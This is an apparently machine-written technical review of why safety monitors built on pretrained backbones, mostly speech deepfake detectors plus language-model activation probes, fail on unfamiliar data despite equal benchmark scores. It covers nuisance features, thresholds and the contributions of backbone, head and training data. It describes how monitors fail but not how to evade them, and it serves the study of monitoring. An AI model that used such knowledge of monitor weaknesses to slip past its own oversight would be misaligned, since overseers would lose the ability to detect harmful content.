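# Why pretrained models with similar benchmark scores differ as the basis for safety monitors

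## What a monitor built on a pretrained model consists of

A safety monitor is a classifier that flags inputs or outputs of concern, such as a cloned voice on a bank's telephone line, a generated photograph presented as news, or a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers seldom build one from scratch. They usually run the input through a large model already trained on large amounts of speech, images or text, and train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally. The large model is the monitor's backbone, and the small classifier is its head. Speech researchers call the two parts the front-end and back-end, as El Kheir, Das and colleagues do in *DeepFense* (2026), a toolkit for building detectors of synthetic speech.

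A developer can usually choose from several pretrained models, often with similar published test scores. Monitors built on these models can still perform very differently on recordings, pictures or prompts unlike those in the tests. The difference could arise at any of several stages between the input and the alarm.

### From backbone to alarm

In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) used WavLM Base for a simple speech monitor. WavLM Base is a speech model with about 94 million weights, pretrained on 960 hours of recorded speech. It cuts a recording into steps of 20 milliseconds and passes them through 12 layers. For every step, each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers, called activations. These vectors are the model's representation of the recording.

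The developer next picks a layer. Early layers make acoustic detail easier to extract, while middle layers favour the sounds and words of speech. Elabid and Arar trained a separate head on each of the 12 layers and used a held-out development set to select layer 3. Layer 5 performed best on the main test set and layer 4 on recordings from elsewhere, so the choice of layer depends on the data used to make it.

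A four-second clip yields about 200 vectors at the chosen layer, but the head takes only one. Pooling combines them, most simply by averaging over time. For a language model, the average runs over tokens, the word fragments in which the model processes text. Averaging can obscure a short harmful passage in a long prompt, because ten incriminating tokens in a prompt of ten thousand carry a thousandth of the weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in monitors for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The monitors read a layer from the middle of the model, and one of the remedies for long prompts was to keep the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them.

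The head turns the pooled vector x into a score. A linear head computes s = w·x + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b. A linear head on a backbone whose weights stay fixed is called a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a linear probe's score changes only when the part of x that lies along w changes. Elabid and Arar used a more complex head, a two-layer network with 98,690 weights, about a thousandth of the size of its backbone.

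The head learns those weights from labelled examples. For the speech monitor, these were 2,580 genuine and 22,800 fake utterances from ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for this task. The head learns to use whatever separates the two classes in these examples, which may include differences unrelated to fakery. Genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 begin with more silence than the fakes, with a median of 0.77 seconds against 0.05 seconds in the test portion. Silence is therefore a nuisance feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in the training data but not when the monitor is in use.

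The last component is the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic. Monitors that detect fake images can be even simpler. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one linear layer on an image encoder, PE-Core, and classified an image as fake when the estimated probability that it was fake reached 0.5.

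### Why developers reuse a backbone, and whether they alter it

A language model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the monitor adds only the computation for the head. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the compute required. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the computational saving at six orders of magnitude for probes that flag high-stakes conversations. A speech or image detector needs its encoder run specifically for detection, so the saving comes in training instead. The developer extracts the features once, stores them, and can then train many heads quickly.

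The other reason for using a small head is that it needs few labelled examples. Tsatsos estimates that a linear probe needs a few hundred, and trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 images, while one rival training set has 288,000 and another 4 million. A small head is also easy to replace when the policy or the underlying model changes, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists among its advantages for safety work.

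All these examples keep the backbone's pretrained weights frozen. The alternative is to fine-tune the backbone, which means training it further on the monitoring task together with the head. Most recent speech detectors do this, and it often lowers the error on familiar data. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) makes the case for fine-tuning in image detection. A frozen CLIP encoder gathers real photographs into a tight cluster and leaves most generated ones scattered outside, but it is less accurate because it was not trained to recognise generated content. Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, warn that fine-tuning on specific attacks could worsen results on unfamiliar ones, though they did not test this. Fine-tuning is also harder to apply to a language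 model in service, because the backbone is the product itself and retraining it for monitoring would change what users get.

Freezing the backbone also helps researchers find out why monitors differ. If two monitors share a frozen backbone, any difference between them must come from the layer, the pooling, the head or the data. Fine-tuning also changes the backbone, which makes the effects of these choices harder to separate.

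### How tests score a monitor

Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms. Researchers mostly use one of two metrics when they want a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, and 50% is chance. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Work on probes sometimes reports 1 minus AUROC as probe error.

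Both numbers measure only how well the scores rank the examples. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the EER unchanged. They report that a well-known speech detector had an EER of 0.21% on the ASVspoof 2019 test data and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures. Achieving the 11.2% requires choosing the threshold with the In-the-Wild labels, which no one has in deployment. With the threshold carried over from ASVspoof, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. Tsatsos found the same weakness in language-model probes, where a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one test set caught between 19% and 34% in another.

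Most of the evidence about monitors depends on the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, which the two speech collections also illustrate. An in-distribution test uses the same kind of data as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data that differs in some way, such as its generator, recording condition, domain or wording. The boundary is not sharp. For example, only two of the thirteen synthesis methods in the ASVspoof test portion reuse algorithms from the training portion, but the recordings come from the same database and share its characteristics, including silence. In-the-Wild has much less in common with the training data. One version of Elabid and Arar's monitor had an EER of 1.48% on the ASVspoof test portion and 18.3% on In-the-Wild.

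Some of the features that help a monitor pass an in-distribution test may be worthless on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how features that were predictive in training may become irrelevant or misleading elsewhere, and both happened with silence in fake speech detection. Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on only the lengths of the silences, and it reached an EER of 18.8% on the ASVspoof test set. On In-the-Wild, where fakes tend to start with a longer silence than real recordings, such classifiers had EERs between 49% and 58%, which is about chance or worse.

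General benchmarks test backbones on tasks that are even less like a monitor's. SUPERB, the standard benchmark for speech models, freezes the backbone and trains small heads for tasks such as speech recognition, speaker recognition and emotion recognition. A good score means that a small head can easily read words, voices and emotions from the representation, but not necessarily the traces of a speech synthesiser. Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) note in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* that neither SUPERB nor its successors included detection of fakes. Benchmarks for other kinds of model have the same gap. Those for image encoders commonly test recognition of content, which can be the same in real and generated images. Those for language models mostly grade answers, whereas a probe reads activations halfway through the network. Wu and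 Wei (2026) start from this difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, noting that a probe's performance can't be known beforehand from either the model or the labels.

### Two backbones with the same score

As an invented example, suppose that each backbone outputs two numbers per input, one for the concept (say, traces of synthesis) and one for a nuisance feature (say, silence), each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In backbone A, the two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on the concept coordinate, and +0.5 and −0.5 on the nuisance coordinate. In backbone B, the means are ±0.5 on the concept coordinate and ±1.5 on the nuisance coordinate.

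The positive class has mean vector m, which is (1.5, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B. A linear head with weights w gives scores centred on +w·m for the positive class and −w·m for the negative class, with a standard deviation of |w|, the length of w. By symmetry, misses and false alarms are equally frequent at a threshold of zero, so the EER is Φ(−w·m/|w|), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

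The head that performs best in-distribution has w pointing in the same direction as m. The ratio w·m/|w| then equals the length of m, which is √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.58 for both backbones, and Φ(−1.58) is about 5.7%. The AUROC for both is Φ(√2 × 1.58), or 0.987, by a standard formula that Tsatsos also uses. An in-distribution test of any size can't distinguish these two monitors.

Suppose the heads stay the same, but the nuisance coordinate no longer depends on the label, so its mean is zero for both classes and its noise is unchanged. For A, w·m falls from 2.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Dividing by 1.58 gives 1.42, and the EER is 7.7%. For B, w·m falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the ratio falls to 0.16, and the EER rises to 43.7%, which is close to chance.

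A developer who knew about the problem could give the nuisance coordinate a weight of zero. The ratio would then equal the concept mean, which is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

| EER | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|
| Best in-distribution head, in-distribution | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Same head, nuisance coordinate uninformative | 7.7% | 43.7% |
| Head that ignores the nuisance coordinate | 6.7% | 30.9% |

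A better head therefore recovers about 13 of the 38 percentage points that B had lost. The rest of the loss comes from the backbone. Once the nuisance coordinate carries no information, a head can use only the concept coordinate, which in B separates the classes so weakly that no head can achieve an error rate below 30.9%.

The better head is also hard to find. On data like the training data, it would have 30.9% error on backbone B, against 5.7% for the head that relies on the nuisance, so anyone tuning B's monitor on such data would reject it. Choosing the better head requires examples in which the nuisance doesn't predict the label, and whether those are available depends on the training data. Fine-tuning could in principle strengthen the concept coordinate in B, but it has the same problem: as long as both coordinates correlate with the label, the training data provides little incentive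 to do so.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the developer isn't told which directions are nuisances. A new head can still repair part of a failure. When Elabid and Arar trimmed the silence from their test audio, the monitor's EER rose from 1.48% to 7.75%. Training a new head on trimmed audio over the same frozen WavLM lowered it to 5.99%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. The layer and the pooling also stayed fixed, so the backbone may not account for all of the remaining loss. Changing the head has helped more with images. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that a different starting point for the linear head, on an unchanged encoder, raised the average over nine sets of images from real-world use from 84.8% to 92.9%.

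A developer can't safely assume that retraining the head will be enough, although there is a respectable argument that the head is usually at fault. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks that seem to rely on nuisance features have often learned the right features as well, but the final layer gives the wrong ones too much weight. If this holds generally, most backbones resemble A, or a version of B with a much stronger concept coordinate, and a retrained head will do. But *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, with examples from medical imaging to language processing, that models with equally strong test results in the training domain can behave very differently in deployment. A and B can have the same benchmark score, so a developer can't use it to choose between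 them before the unfamiliar data arrive.

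## How much the backbone, the classifier head and the training data each contribute

The monitors on backbones A and B differed only in their backbone, so the backbone explained any difference in their performance. Real monitors usually differ in several components at once. To separate the effects, researchers can choose several backbones, heads and training sets, train a monitor for every combination and test them all on the same data. They then average the error over all the monitors that share a backbone, and do the same for each head and each training set. If the averages differ widely between backbones but only slightly between heads, they conclude that the backbone strongly affects performance and the head hardly matters.

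The gap between the best and worst average is easy to compute, but it depends on only two of the options, so one exceptionally bad training set can make training data look decisive. Averages also hide interactions, which occur when the effect of one component depends on another. Suppose backbone C has an EER of 10% with head 1 and 30% with head 2, while backbone D has 30% with head 1 and 10% with head 2. Both backbones and both heads average 20%, so the gaps are zero even though the wrong pairing triples the error.

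A variance decomposition avoids both problems. It splits the error of the monitor with backbone b, head h and training set t into

y(b,h,t) = μ + B(b) + H(h) + T(t) + I(b,h,t),

where μ is the average over the whole grid. B(b) is the distance of backbone b's average from μ, and H(h) and T(t) are the same for the head and the training set. I(b,h,t) is whatever these averages fail to predict, which means the interactions. If every combination occurs once, the variance of y is the sum of the variances of the four terms, and each term has a share of the total. For C and D, the interactions have all of it.

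### The DeepFense grid

El Kheir and colleagues used their DeepFense toolkit to combine four backbones, four heads and six training sets. They trained each of the 96 combinations three times from different random seeds and tested them on 13 datasets in English, Chinese, Spanish and mixtures of languages. Three of the backbones, Wav2Vec2, WavLM and HuBERT, learned from unlabelled speech by filling in masked stretches. The fourth, EAT, learned from general audio. The simplest head, MLP, is a small feedforward network. AASIST is a graph network that relates frequencies to moments in time, Nes2Net is convolutional, and TCM uses attention.

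| Component | Mean EER of each option | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Wav2Vec2 25.5%, EAT 31.4%, WavLM 32.4%, HuBERT 33.6% | 8.1 points |
| Head | AASIST 30.3%, Nes2Net 30.7%, TCM 30.8%, MLP 31.1% | 0.8 points |
| Training set | CodecFake 22.3%, HABLA 25.2%, ASVspoof 5 26.9%, ASVspoof 2019 28.2%, PartialSpoof 31.0%, ADD23 50.8% | 28.5 points |

In a rough variance decomposition, the training set accounts for about 79% of the total variance in performance, the backbone for 9%, the classifier head for 0.1%, and interactions and leftover random variation for 12%. The estimate uses the standard deviation that El Kheir and colleagues report among the 16 monitors sharing each training set. The averages of the six training sets have a variance of 87.6 squared percentage points. Among monitors with the same training set, the variance averages 23.4, of which the backbone averages account for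 9.7, the head averages for 0.1, and interactions and random variation for the other 13.6. El Kheir and colleagues conclude that the choice of backbone "dominates overall performance variance". The backbone does matter much more than the head, but the training set matters more than either.

Most of the training set's contribution comes from ADD23, a Chinese collection. Without it, the range across training sets shrinks to 8.7 points, about the same as the range across backbones. The variance between training sets falls to 8.5, while the variance among monitors trained on the same set is 20.1. The backbone, the head and all the interactions then account for about 70% of the total variance. The claim that the backbone dominates is therefore defensible only for the other five training sets.

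There is a good case for leaving ADD23 out. Monitors trained on it averaged an EER of 50.6% on the Chinese test sets, including ADD23's own, while monitors trained on CodecFake, a collection of speech from generators based on audio codecs, averaged 28.4%. El Kheir and colleagues attribute ADD23's poor result to a mismatch in synthesis methods. A mismatch alone should push the EER towards 50%, but *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (El Kheir, Samih and colleagues, 2025) had already reported EERs of 54% to 74% on ADD23's two test sets for monitors trained on ADD23. An EER of 74% means the monitor ranks the two classes mostly in reverse, which suggests either a labelling error or a nuisance feature whose link to the classes reverses between training and test data, as happened with silence on In-the-Wild. Neither paper tests these explanations. A developer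 would in any case notice such a failure on the dataset's own test portion and look for other data.

The interactions are easiest to see in a separate analysis of errors by speaker gender, for which El Kheir and colleagues pooled six test sets. These are the EERs for male speakers, all with the AASIST head:

| Backbone | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on CodecFake |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 18.3% | 16.2% |
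| HuBERT | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| WavLM | 34.7% | 17.4% |
| EAT | 57.8% | 18.2% |

Better training data nearly removed the advantage of the better backbone. The choice of backbone made a difference of almost 40 points with ASVspoof 2019 as the training set, but less than 3 with CodecFake, where HuBERT, the worst backbone on average over the whole grid, came first. The results for female speakers followed the same pattern. The pool includes the test portions of both training collections, so neither column is purely out-of-distribution.

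### What the backbone names stand for

Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are model families whose members can differ in size and pretraining data. DeepFense's published HuBERT recipe loads the large version pretrained on Libri-Light, a collection of English audiobooks, and its WavLM recipe loads WavLM Large. Both recipes fine-tuned the backbone. All 96 combinations in the grid probably did too, because they used a learning rate of one millionth, which DeepFense's tutorial recommends for training the backbone and head together but not for frozen backbones.

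The evidence on Wav2Vec2 is indirect. El Kheir and colleagues' example configuration for the toolkit uses XLS-R 300M, a multilingual Wav2Vec2 model, and so does ArabicSpeech's *ArA-DF-Baseline*, a detector trained with DeepFense. XLS-R was pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). If the grid also used XLS-R, Wav2Vec2's lead may come more from the amount and variety of its pretraining data than from its design.

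A second comparison helps here because it includes both XLS-R and an English-only Wav2Vec2. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, fine-tuned four backbones, each with 24 layers and about 316 million weights. With the same head (ResNet, a 34-layer convolutional network) and the same training data, they obtained these EERs:

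| Backbone | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 2.0% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| WavLM Large | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large (English) | 9.0% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| HuBERT Large | 15.1% | 9.4% | 18.2% |

XLS-R and the English Wav2Vec2 share an architecture and differ mainly in pretraining data, yet XLS-R's average error is little more than half that of the English Wav2Vec2. Dao and colleagues used In-the-Wild to choose which version of each monitor to keep, so the In-the-Wild results somewhat understate the errors, but the order stays the same without them. The order is very different on ASVspoof 5, where XLS-R comes last. Dao and colleagues suspect that this is because developers of several ASVspoof 5 attacks also used Libri-Light, on which HuBERT and the English Wav2Vec2 were pretrained. If so, pretraining on the material used to make the fakes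 could help a backbone on that test and nowhere else.

Dao and colleagues found, as in DeepFense, that the choice of head mattered less than the choice of backbone. They tried four heads on XLS-R in three training scenarios, and the average errors of the best and worst heads differed by 1.7, 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 12.4 points for the backbones. XLS-R was the best backbone and HuBERT the worst, which matches DeepFense if its Wav2Vec2 was XLS-R. They compared heads only on XLS-R and backbones only with ResNet, so the results can't show whether a different head would have helped HuBERT more. A small difference in points can also be a large proportion of the error when errors are low. In the first scenario, replacing AASIST with ResNet cut the error by a fifth, from 8.2% to 6.5%.

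### Where the training data matter more

Dao and colleagues compare three training scenarios, each adding data to the one before. The first uses only ASVspoof 5, the second adds MLAAD, a multilingual collection of fake speech, and the third adds ASVspoof 2019 and VCTK, a collection of genuine speech. With XLS-R and ResNet, the average EER falls from 6.5% to 5.7% and then 4.2%. These drops are modest compared with the differences between backbones, but they are averages of much larger changes in opposite directions.

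On HABLA, the Spanish collection, adding MLAAD lowered the EER from 17.9% to 3.0%, although MLAAD contains only about eight hours of Spanish fakes. Without MLAAD, even the best head had an EER of 13.6%. On the ASVspoof 5 test set, the same addition raised the error from 4.7% to 12.4%. The error rose only on recordings that had passed through a codec, the software that compresses audio for storage or transmission. On uncompressed recordings, it fell from 0.95% to 0.53%. When Dao and colleagues plotted the monitor's internal vectors, examples clustered by source dataset as well as by class, and genuine ASVspoof 5 speech had moved towards the fakes. The backbone and head were the same throughout, so the monitor must have learned to use features of the recording channel from the extra data.

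DeepFense also shows that results depend on how well the training data match the test data. On CodecFake's own test set, monitors trained on CodecFake had an average error rate of 8.6%, compared with 44.9% for those trained on ASVspoof 2019. This test set accounts for almost half of the difference between the two training sets' overall averages. CodecFake training also did best on In-the-Wild, at 12.8%, so familiarity with its own fakes doesn't fully explain its advantage.

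The composition of the data can also determine whether a monitor has a higher error rate for women or for men. In DeepFense's gender analysis, every monitor that used ASVspoof 2019 had a higher EER for women, by up to 12.6 points. Every monitor that used CodecFake, in which about 81% of the utterances are female, had a higher EER for men. With either dataset, changing the backbone changed the size of the gap but not which gender had the higher EER.

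### Whether fine-tuning makes the choice of backbone less important

Fine-tuning could have made the heads in both comparisons look more alike than they are. It adjusts hundreds of millions of backbone weights to whichever head is attached, so a weak head can receive features that suit it, whereas a frozen backbone gives every head the same features.

In their layer study, El Kheir and colleagues compared a feedforward head with AASIST on frozen, small versions of Wav2Vec2, WavLM and HuBERT. In one test, they trained on Chinese recordings containing fake passages and tested on ASVspoof, and the head mattered more than the backbone. With all 12 layers, the simpler feedforward head had EERs between 17.6% and 19.0% on the three backbones, while AASIST had EERs between 23.2% and 30.2%. On the telephone-quality recordings of ASVspoof 2021, the backbone mattered far more. WavLM had an EER of 29.7%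 with the feedforward head and 39.9% with AASIST, while the other two backbones stayed below 7% with either head.

A stronger objection to the emphasis on backbones comes from El Kheir, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection*. They passed the output of an audio backbone to a language model, which served as the head and answered "real" or "fake". They conclude that fine-tuning the backbone is the main factor in generalisation. Because the language model gives words instead of scores, they measured macro-F1, which combines missed and wrongly flagged examples for each class and averages over the two classes. Higher is better, and 100% is perfect. All the monitors learned from ASVspoof 2019, and the averages cover four test sets:

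| Backbone | Frozen backbone, adapted language model | Fine-tuned backbone, adapted language model | Fine-tuned backbone, frozen language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 87.2% | 86.5% | 91.1% |
| Wav2Vec2 (XLS-R) | 69.0% | 83.4% | 88.4% |
| EAT | 58.7% | 57.9% | 57.3% |

The first two columns differ only in whether the backbone was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised XLS-R's average by 14 points but did not change the averages of EAT or Whisper, a speech recognition model. Whisper's scores on individual datasets did change, rising from 74.2% to 81.5% on In-the-Wild and falling from 88.7% to 68.2% on MLAAD. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's text and table give different figures for some of these runs, including frozen XLS-R on In-the-Wild, which is 54.95% in the text and 33.15% in the table.

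The table supports a narrower conclusion than El Kheir and colleagues draw. Fine-tuning cut the difference between Whisper and XLS-R from 18 points to 3, which makes the choice between these two much less important. EAT remained useless even after fine-tuning. In DeepFense, EAT was also useless after training on ASVspoof 2019, but nearly level with the others after training on CodecFake. This suggests that the failure comes from combining EAT with ASVspoof 2019, not from either alone.

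Good out-of-distribution results don't require fine-tuning either. Serrano and colleagues kept WavLM Large frozen, trained only a small head on ASVspoof 5, and reached an EER of 5.4% on In-the-Wild. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned the same backbone on ASVspoof 5 and MLAAD and reached 7.8%. The heads and training procedures differ too much for this to be a fair test of freezing, and no speech study has yet run a grid that varies freezing along with all the other components.

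### The layer between the backbone and the head

The effect of layer choice is hard to attribute to either the backbone or the head, because the backbone determines what each layer contains, while the developer or the head determines which layers to read. Serrano and colleagues trained a separate averaging head on every layer of six frozen backbones. In all six, the error dropped through the middle layers and rose towards the output. A monitor that reads only the final layer can therefore make a good backbone look poor.

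Serrano and colleagues compared the best single layer with a head called MHFA, which learns a weighted mixture of all layers. For Wav2Vec2 Base, layer 8 had an average EER of 20.7% and the mixture 18.2%. For BEATs, a general audio model, layer 6 had 24.1% and the mixture 25.4%. The averages again combine opposite effects. On Wav2Vec2 Base, the mixture lowered the error on ASVspoof 5 from 20.3% to 12.1% but raised it on MLAAD from 14.3% to 20.2%. They chose the single layers by their results on the test sets, so the single-layer figures show what an ideal choice could achieve. A developer would have to choose without those results, and the learned weights are an unreliable guide. For BEATs and XLS-R, MHFA gave substantial weight to upper layers although single middle layers did best.

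The layer study of 2025 tested detectors with the backbone's upper layers cut off. On the deepfake portion of ASVspoof 2021, HuBERT with the feedforward head had an EER of 9.4% when the head could mix the lowest four layers, and 11.0% with all 12. The difference was much larger for WavLM with AASIST on the telephone portion, where the EER was 21.5% with four layers and 39.9% with 12. Both results suggest that upper layers can add features that lead to errors on new data. However, the upper layers helped detect fakes that alter the background of a recording, where the EER of WavLM with the feedforward head fell from 12.3% with two layers to 2.4% with 12.

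Finished detectors built on the same backbone differ much more. *XLSR SLS*, which describes a detector that fuses many layers of XLS-R, reports an EER of 9.8% on CD-ADD, a collection of fakes from recent synthesisers. *W2V2 AASIST*, which puts AASIST on the same backbone, has an EER of 38.6%. On In-the-Wild, the EERs are 7.5% and 11.2%. The training procedures may differ, so layer fusion might not explain the whole gap. But if fusion counts as part of the head, the 29-point gap on CD-ADD makes it unlikely that heads are interchangeable. The DeepFense recipes for HuBERT and WavLM have no setting for mixing layers, which suggests that the grid did not include layer fusion.

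Combining backbones can also offset the weaknesses of a single one. BEATs at its best layer had an EER of 42.0% on In-the-Wild, not far from chance, but 4.1% on MLAAD. When Serrano and colleagues combined the scores of BEATs, XLS-R, WavLM Large and MMS (a larger multilingual model), each with an MHFA head, the EER was 6.4% on In-the-Wild and 5.8% on MLAAD. They suggest that running several backbones only as far as their middle layers may be a better use of computation than running one to the end.

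### How far the claim about heads extends

The evidence that the backbone matters more than the head is strongest when the backbones are fine-tuned, the results are averaged over many tests, and the heads are established designs that receive the same layers. It also extends beyond speech. When El Kheir and colleagues repeated the DeepFense comparison on fake environmental sounds, music and singing, the heads' averages stayed within 2 points of each other, but the best backbone changed. EAT led on environmental sounds and music, while Wav2Vec2 led on singing, with an EER of 8.8% against EAT's 15.3%. Matching the backbone to the type of audio was not always enough. On one set of generated music, MERT, a model pretrained on music, had an EER of 11.9%, compared with about 0.2% for EAT.

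An average over many monitors is a poor guide to how much a better head will improve a particular one. In a smaller DeepFense comparison, El Kheir and colleagues used Wav2Vec2 as the backbone and ASVspoof 2019 as the training data throughout, and tested on ASVspoof 5. The EER was 15.4% with the MLP head and 24.2% with Nes2Net, a difference of 8.8 points. The grid averages differ by only 0.4 points, in favour of Nes2Net. Results can also vary for the same design. Their version of Wav2Vec2 with AASIST had an EER of 7.2% on In-the-Wild, compared with 10.5% in earlier results, so details of implementation and training can outweigh the average difference between heads.

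## Speech encoders with equal test scores and unequal errors in use

A speech monitor is usually built on an encoder, a network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. Encoders learn from unlabelled speech, using a training task whose answers come from the recording itself. They differ mainly in that task, in the amount and variety of speech they learn from, and in size. Researchers have used all of these differences to explain why some encoders detect fake speech better than others with the same test score.

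### How speech encoders learn

Some older encoders learned by reconstruction. APC predicts the next moments of a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Mockingjay and TERA fill in masked parts of the spectrogram. The encoder wav2vec 2.0 instead learned from a contrastive task, in which it only has to pick the right content for each masked step from a set that includes wrong answers.

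HuBERT learned by masked prediction in rounds called iterations, as Chen, Wu and colleagues explain in *UniSpeech-SAT* (2021). The developers first sort short pieces of speech into numbered clusters by simple acoustic features. The network then receives a recording with gaps, x̃, and predicts the cluster number z_t of each missing step t. Training minimises the sum of −log p(z_t | x̃, t) over the missing steps, which is small when the network gives the correct cluster numbers a high probability. For the next iteration, the developers cluster the network's own vectors to get new cluster numbers and train again.

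WavLM is trained on the same task, but some recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, and the model must still predict the clusters of the original speech. UniSpeech-SAT's training also mixes in second voices. It adds a contrastive task that makes vectors from one recording more similar to each other than to vectors from other recordings, which helps the encoder keep information about who is speaking.

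The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were pretrained on the same 960 hours of English audiobooks. The Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. WavLM Large and UniSpeech-SAT Large used 94,000 hours of English speech, including podcasts, YouTube videos and European Parliament sessions. XLS-R uses the wav2vec 2.0 pretraining task on speech in 128 languages.

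### What SUPERB scores

SUPERB began in 2021 with ten tasks and later grew to 15, covering the content of speech, the speaker, emotion, meaning and the generation of new audio. Its multilingual extension, ML-SUPERB, covers only speech recognition and language identification, according to the catalogue in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025). Each task has a small head whose input is a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers, h̃_t = Σ α_l h_t^l, where the weights α_l are learned, non-negative and sum to 1. The layers are mixed because different tasks need different ones. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found that middle layers were best for identifying speakers and upper layers for recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

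Some of the differences between scores on SUPERB's leaderboard are not statistically significant. In diarisation (working out who is speaking when), there was no significant difference between the error rates of Data2vec Large (5.53%), wav2vec 2.0 Large (5.62%) and HuBERT Large (5.75%). Yang and colleagues advise against ranking encoders whose scores are this close.

Two encoders can also get similar scores because of the training settings. With the default learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, wav2vec 2.0 Base identified 66.7% of speakers and HuBERT Base identified 67.4%. With the best rate that Yang and colleagues found for each model, the scores rose to 75.2% and 81.4%.

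### Ties that break on new recordings

Ali and colleagues built Spoof-SUPERB to apply the same method to fake speech. They froze 20 encoders and trained the same simple head on each, using a weighted mixture of layers, an average over time and a small classifier. All the heads learned from ASVspoof 2019, and the tests covered eight datasets. Famous Figures, one of the eight, is a collection of real and fake speech by well-known people that the same team assembled. These are the EERs of three groups of encoders that tie in-distribution:

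| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Famous Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 2.0% | 20.1% | 29.6% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 2.0% | 16.8% | 46.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 4.7% | 40.9% | 51.9% |
| HuBERT Base | 4.9% | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Data2Vec | 7.7% | 29.2% | 53.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| MAE-AST | 7.7% | 43.6% | 35.2% |

The two Base encoders are the same size and were trained on the same audiobooks, but HuBERT's error on In-the-Wild is almost 14 points lower. Neither is useful on Famous Figures. XLS-R and UniSpeech-SAT have similar errors on In-the-Wild but differ by 17 points on Famous Figures. The last three encoders rank in opposite order on the two collections, although both consist of recordings of public figures. A developer who used In-the-Wild to break the tie would choose Data2Vec, which has the highest error of the three on Famous Figures.

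Ali and colleagues trained each monitor only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. They also don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each encoder, which made a large difference on SUPERB. Gaps of 14 or 17 points are less likely to disappear in a replication, but nobody has published one.

Nearly every encoder was close to chance on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024. The EERs ranged from 40.2% to 57.0%, and XLS-R, the best encoder overall, had 45.4%. UniSpeech-SAT, DeCoAR 2.0 and Mockingjay all had 49.800%, and WavLM Large and MR-HuBERT both had 49.696%. Such different encoders are unlikely to match to three decimal places by coincidence, so large numbers of recordings may have received identical scores, although Ali and colleagues don't discuss this. Either way, the encoders' ranking on this dataset means little. Training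 on fakes from 2019 may be inadequate for detecting those from 2024, whatever the encoder.

### Whether a SUPERB score would have helped

The 2021 paper that introduced WavLM gives overall SUPERB scores for 12 of the encoders in Spoof-SUPERB. Each score is an average over all the tasks, with error rates subtracted from 100% so that higher is always better. Neither paper compares the two rankings, so the correlations below are a new calculation from their published tables. They are Spearman rank correlations, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

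| Spoof-SUPERB test | Rank correlation with SUPERB score |
|---|---|
| Mean of eight test sets | 0.98 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.92 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 0.92 |
| In-the-Wild | 0.50 |
| Famous Figures | 0.22 |

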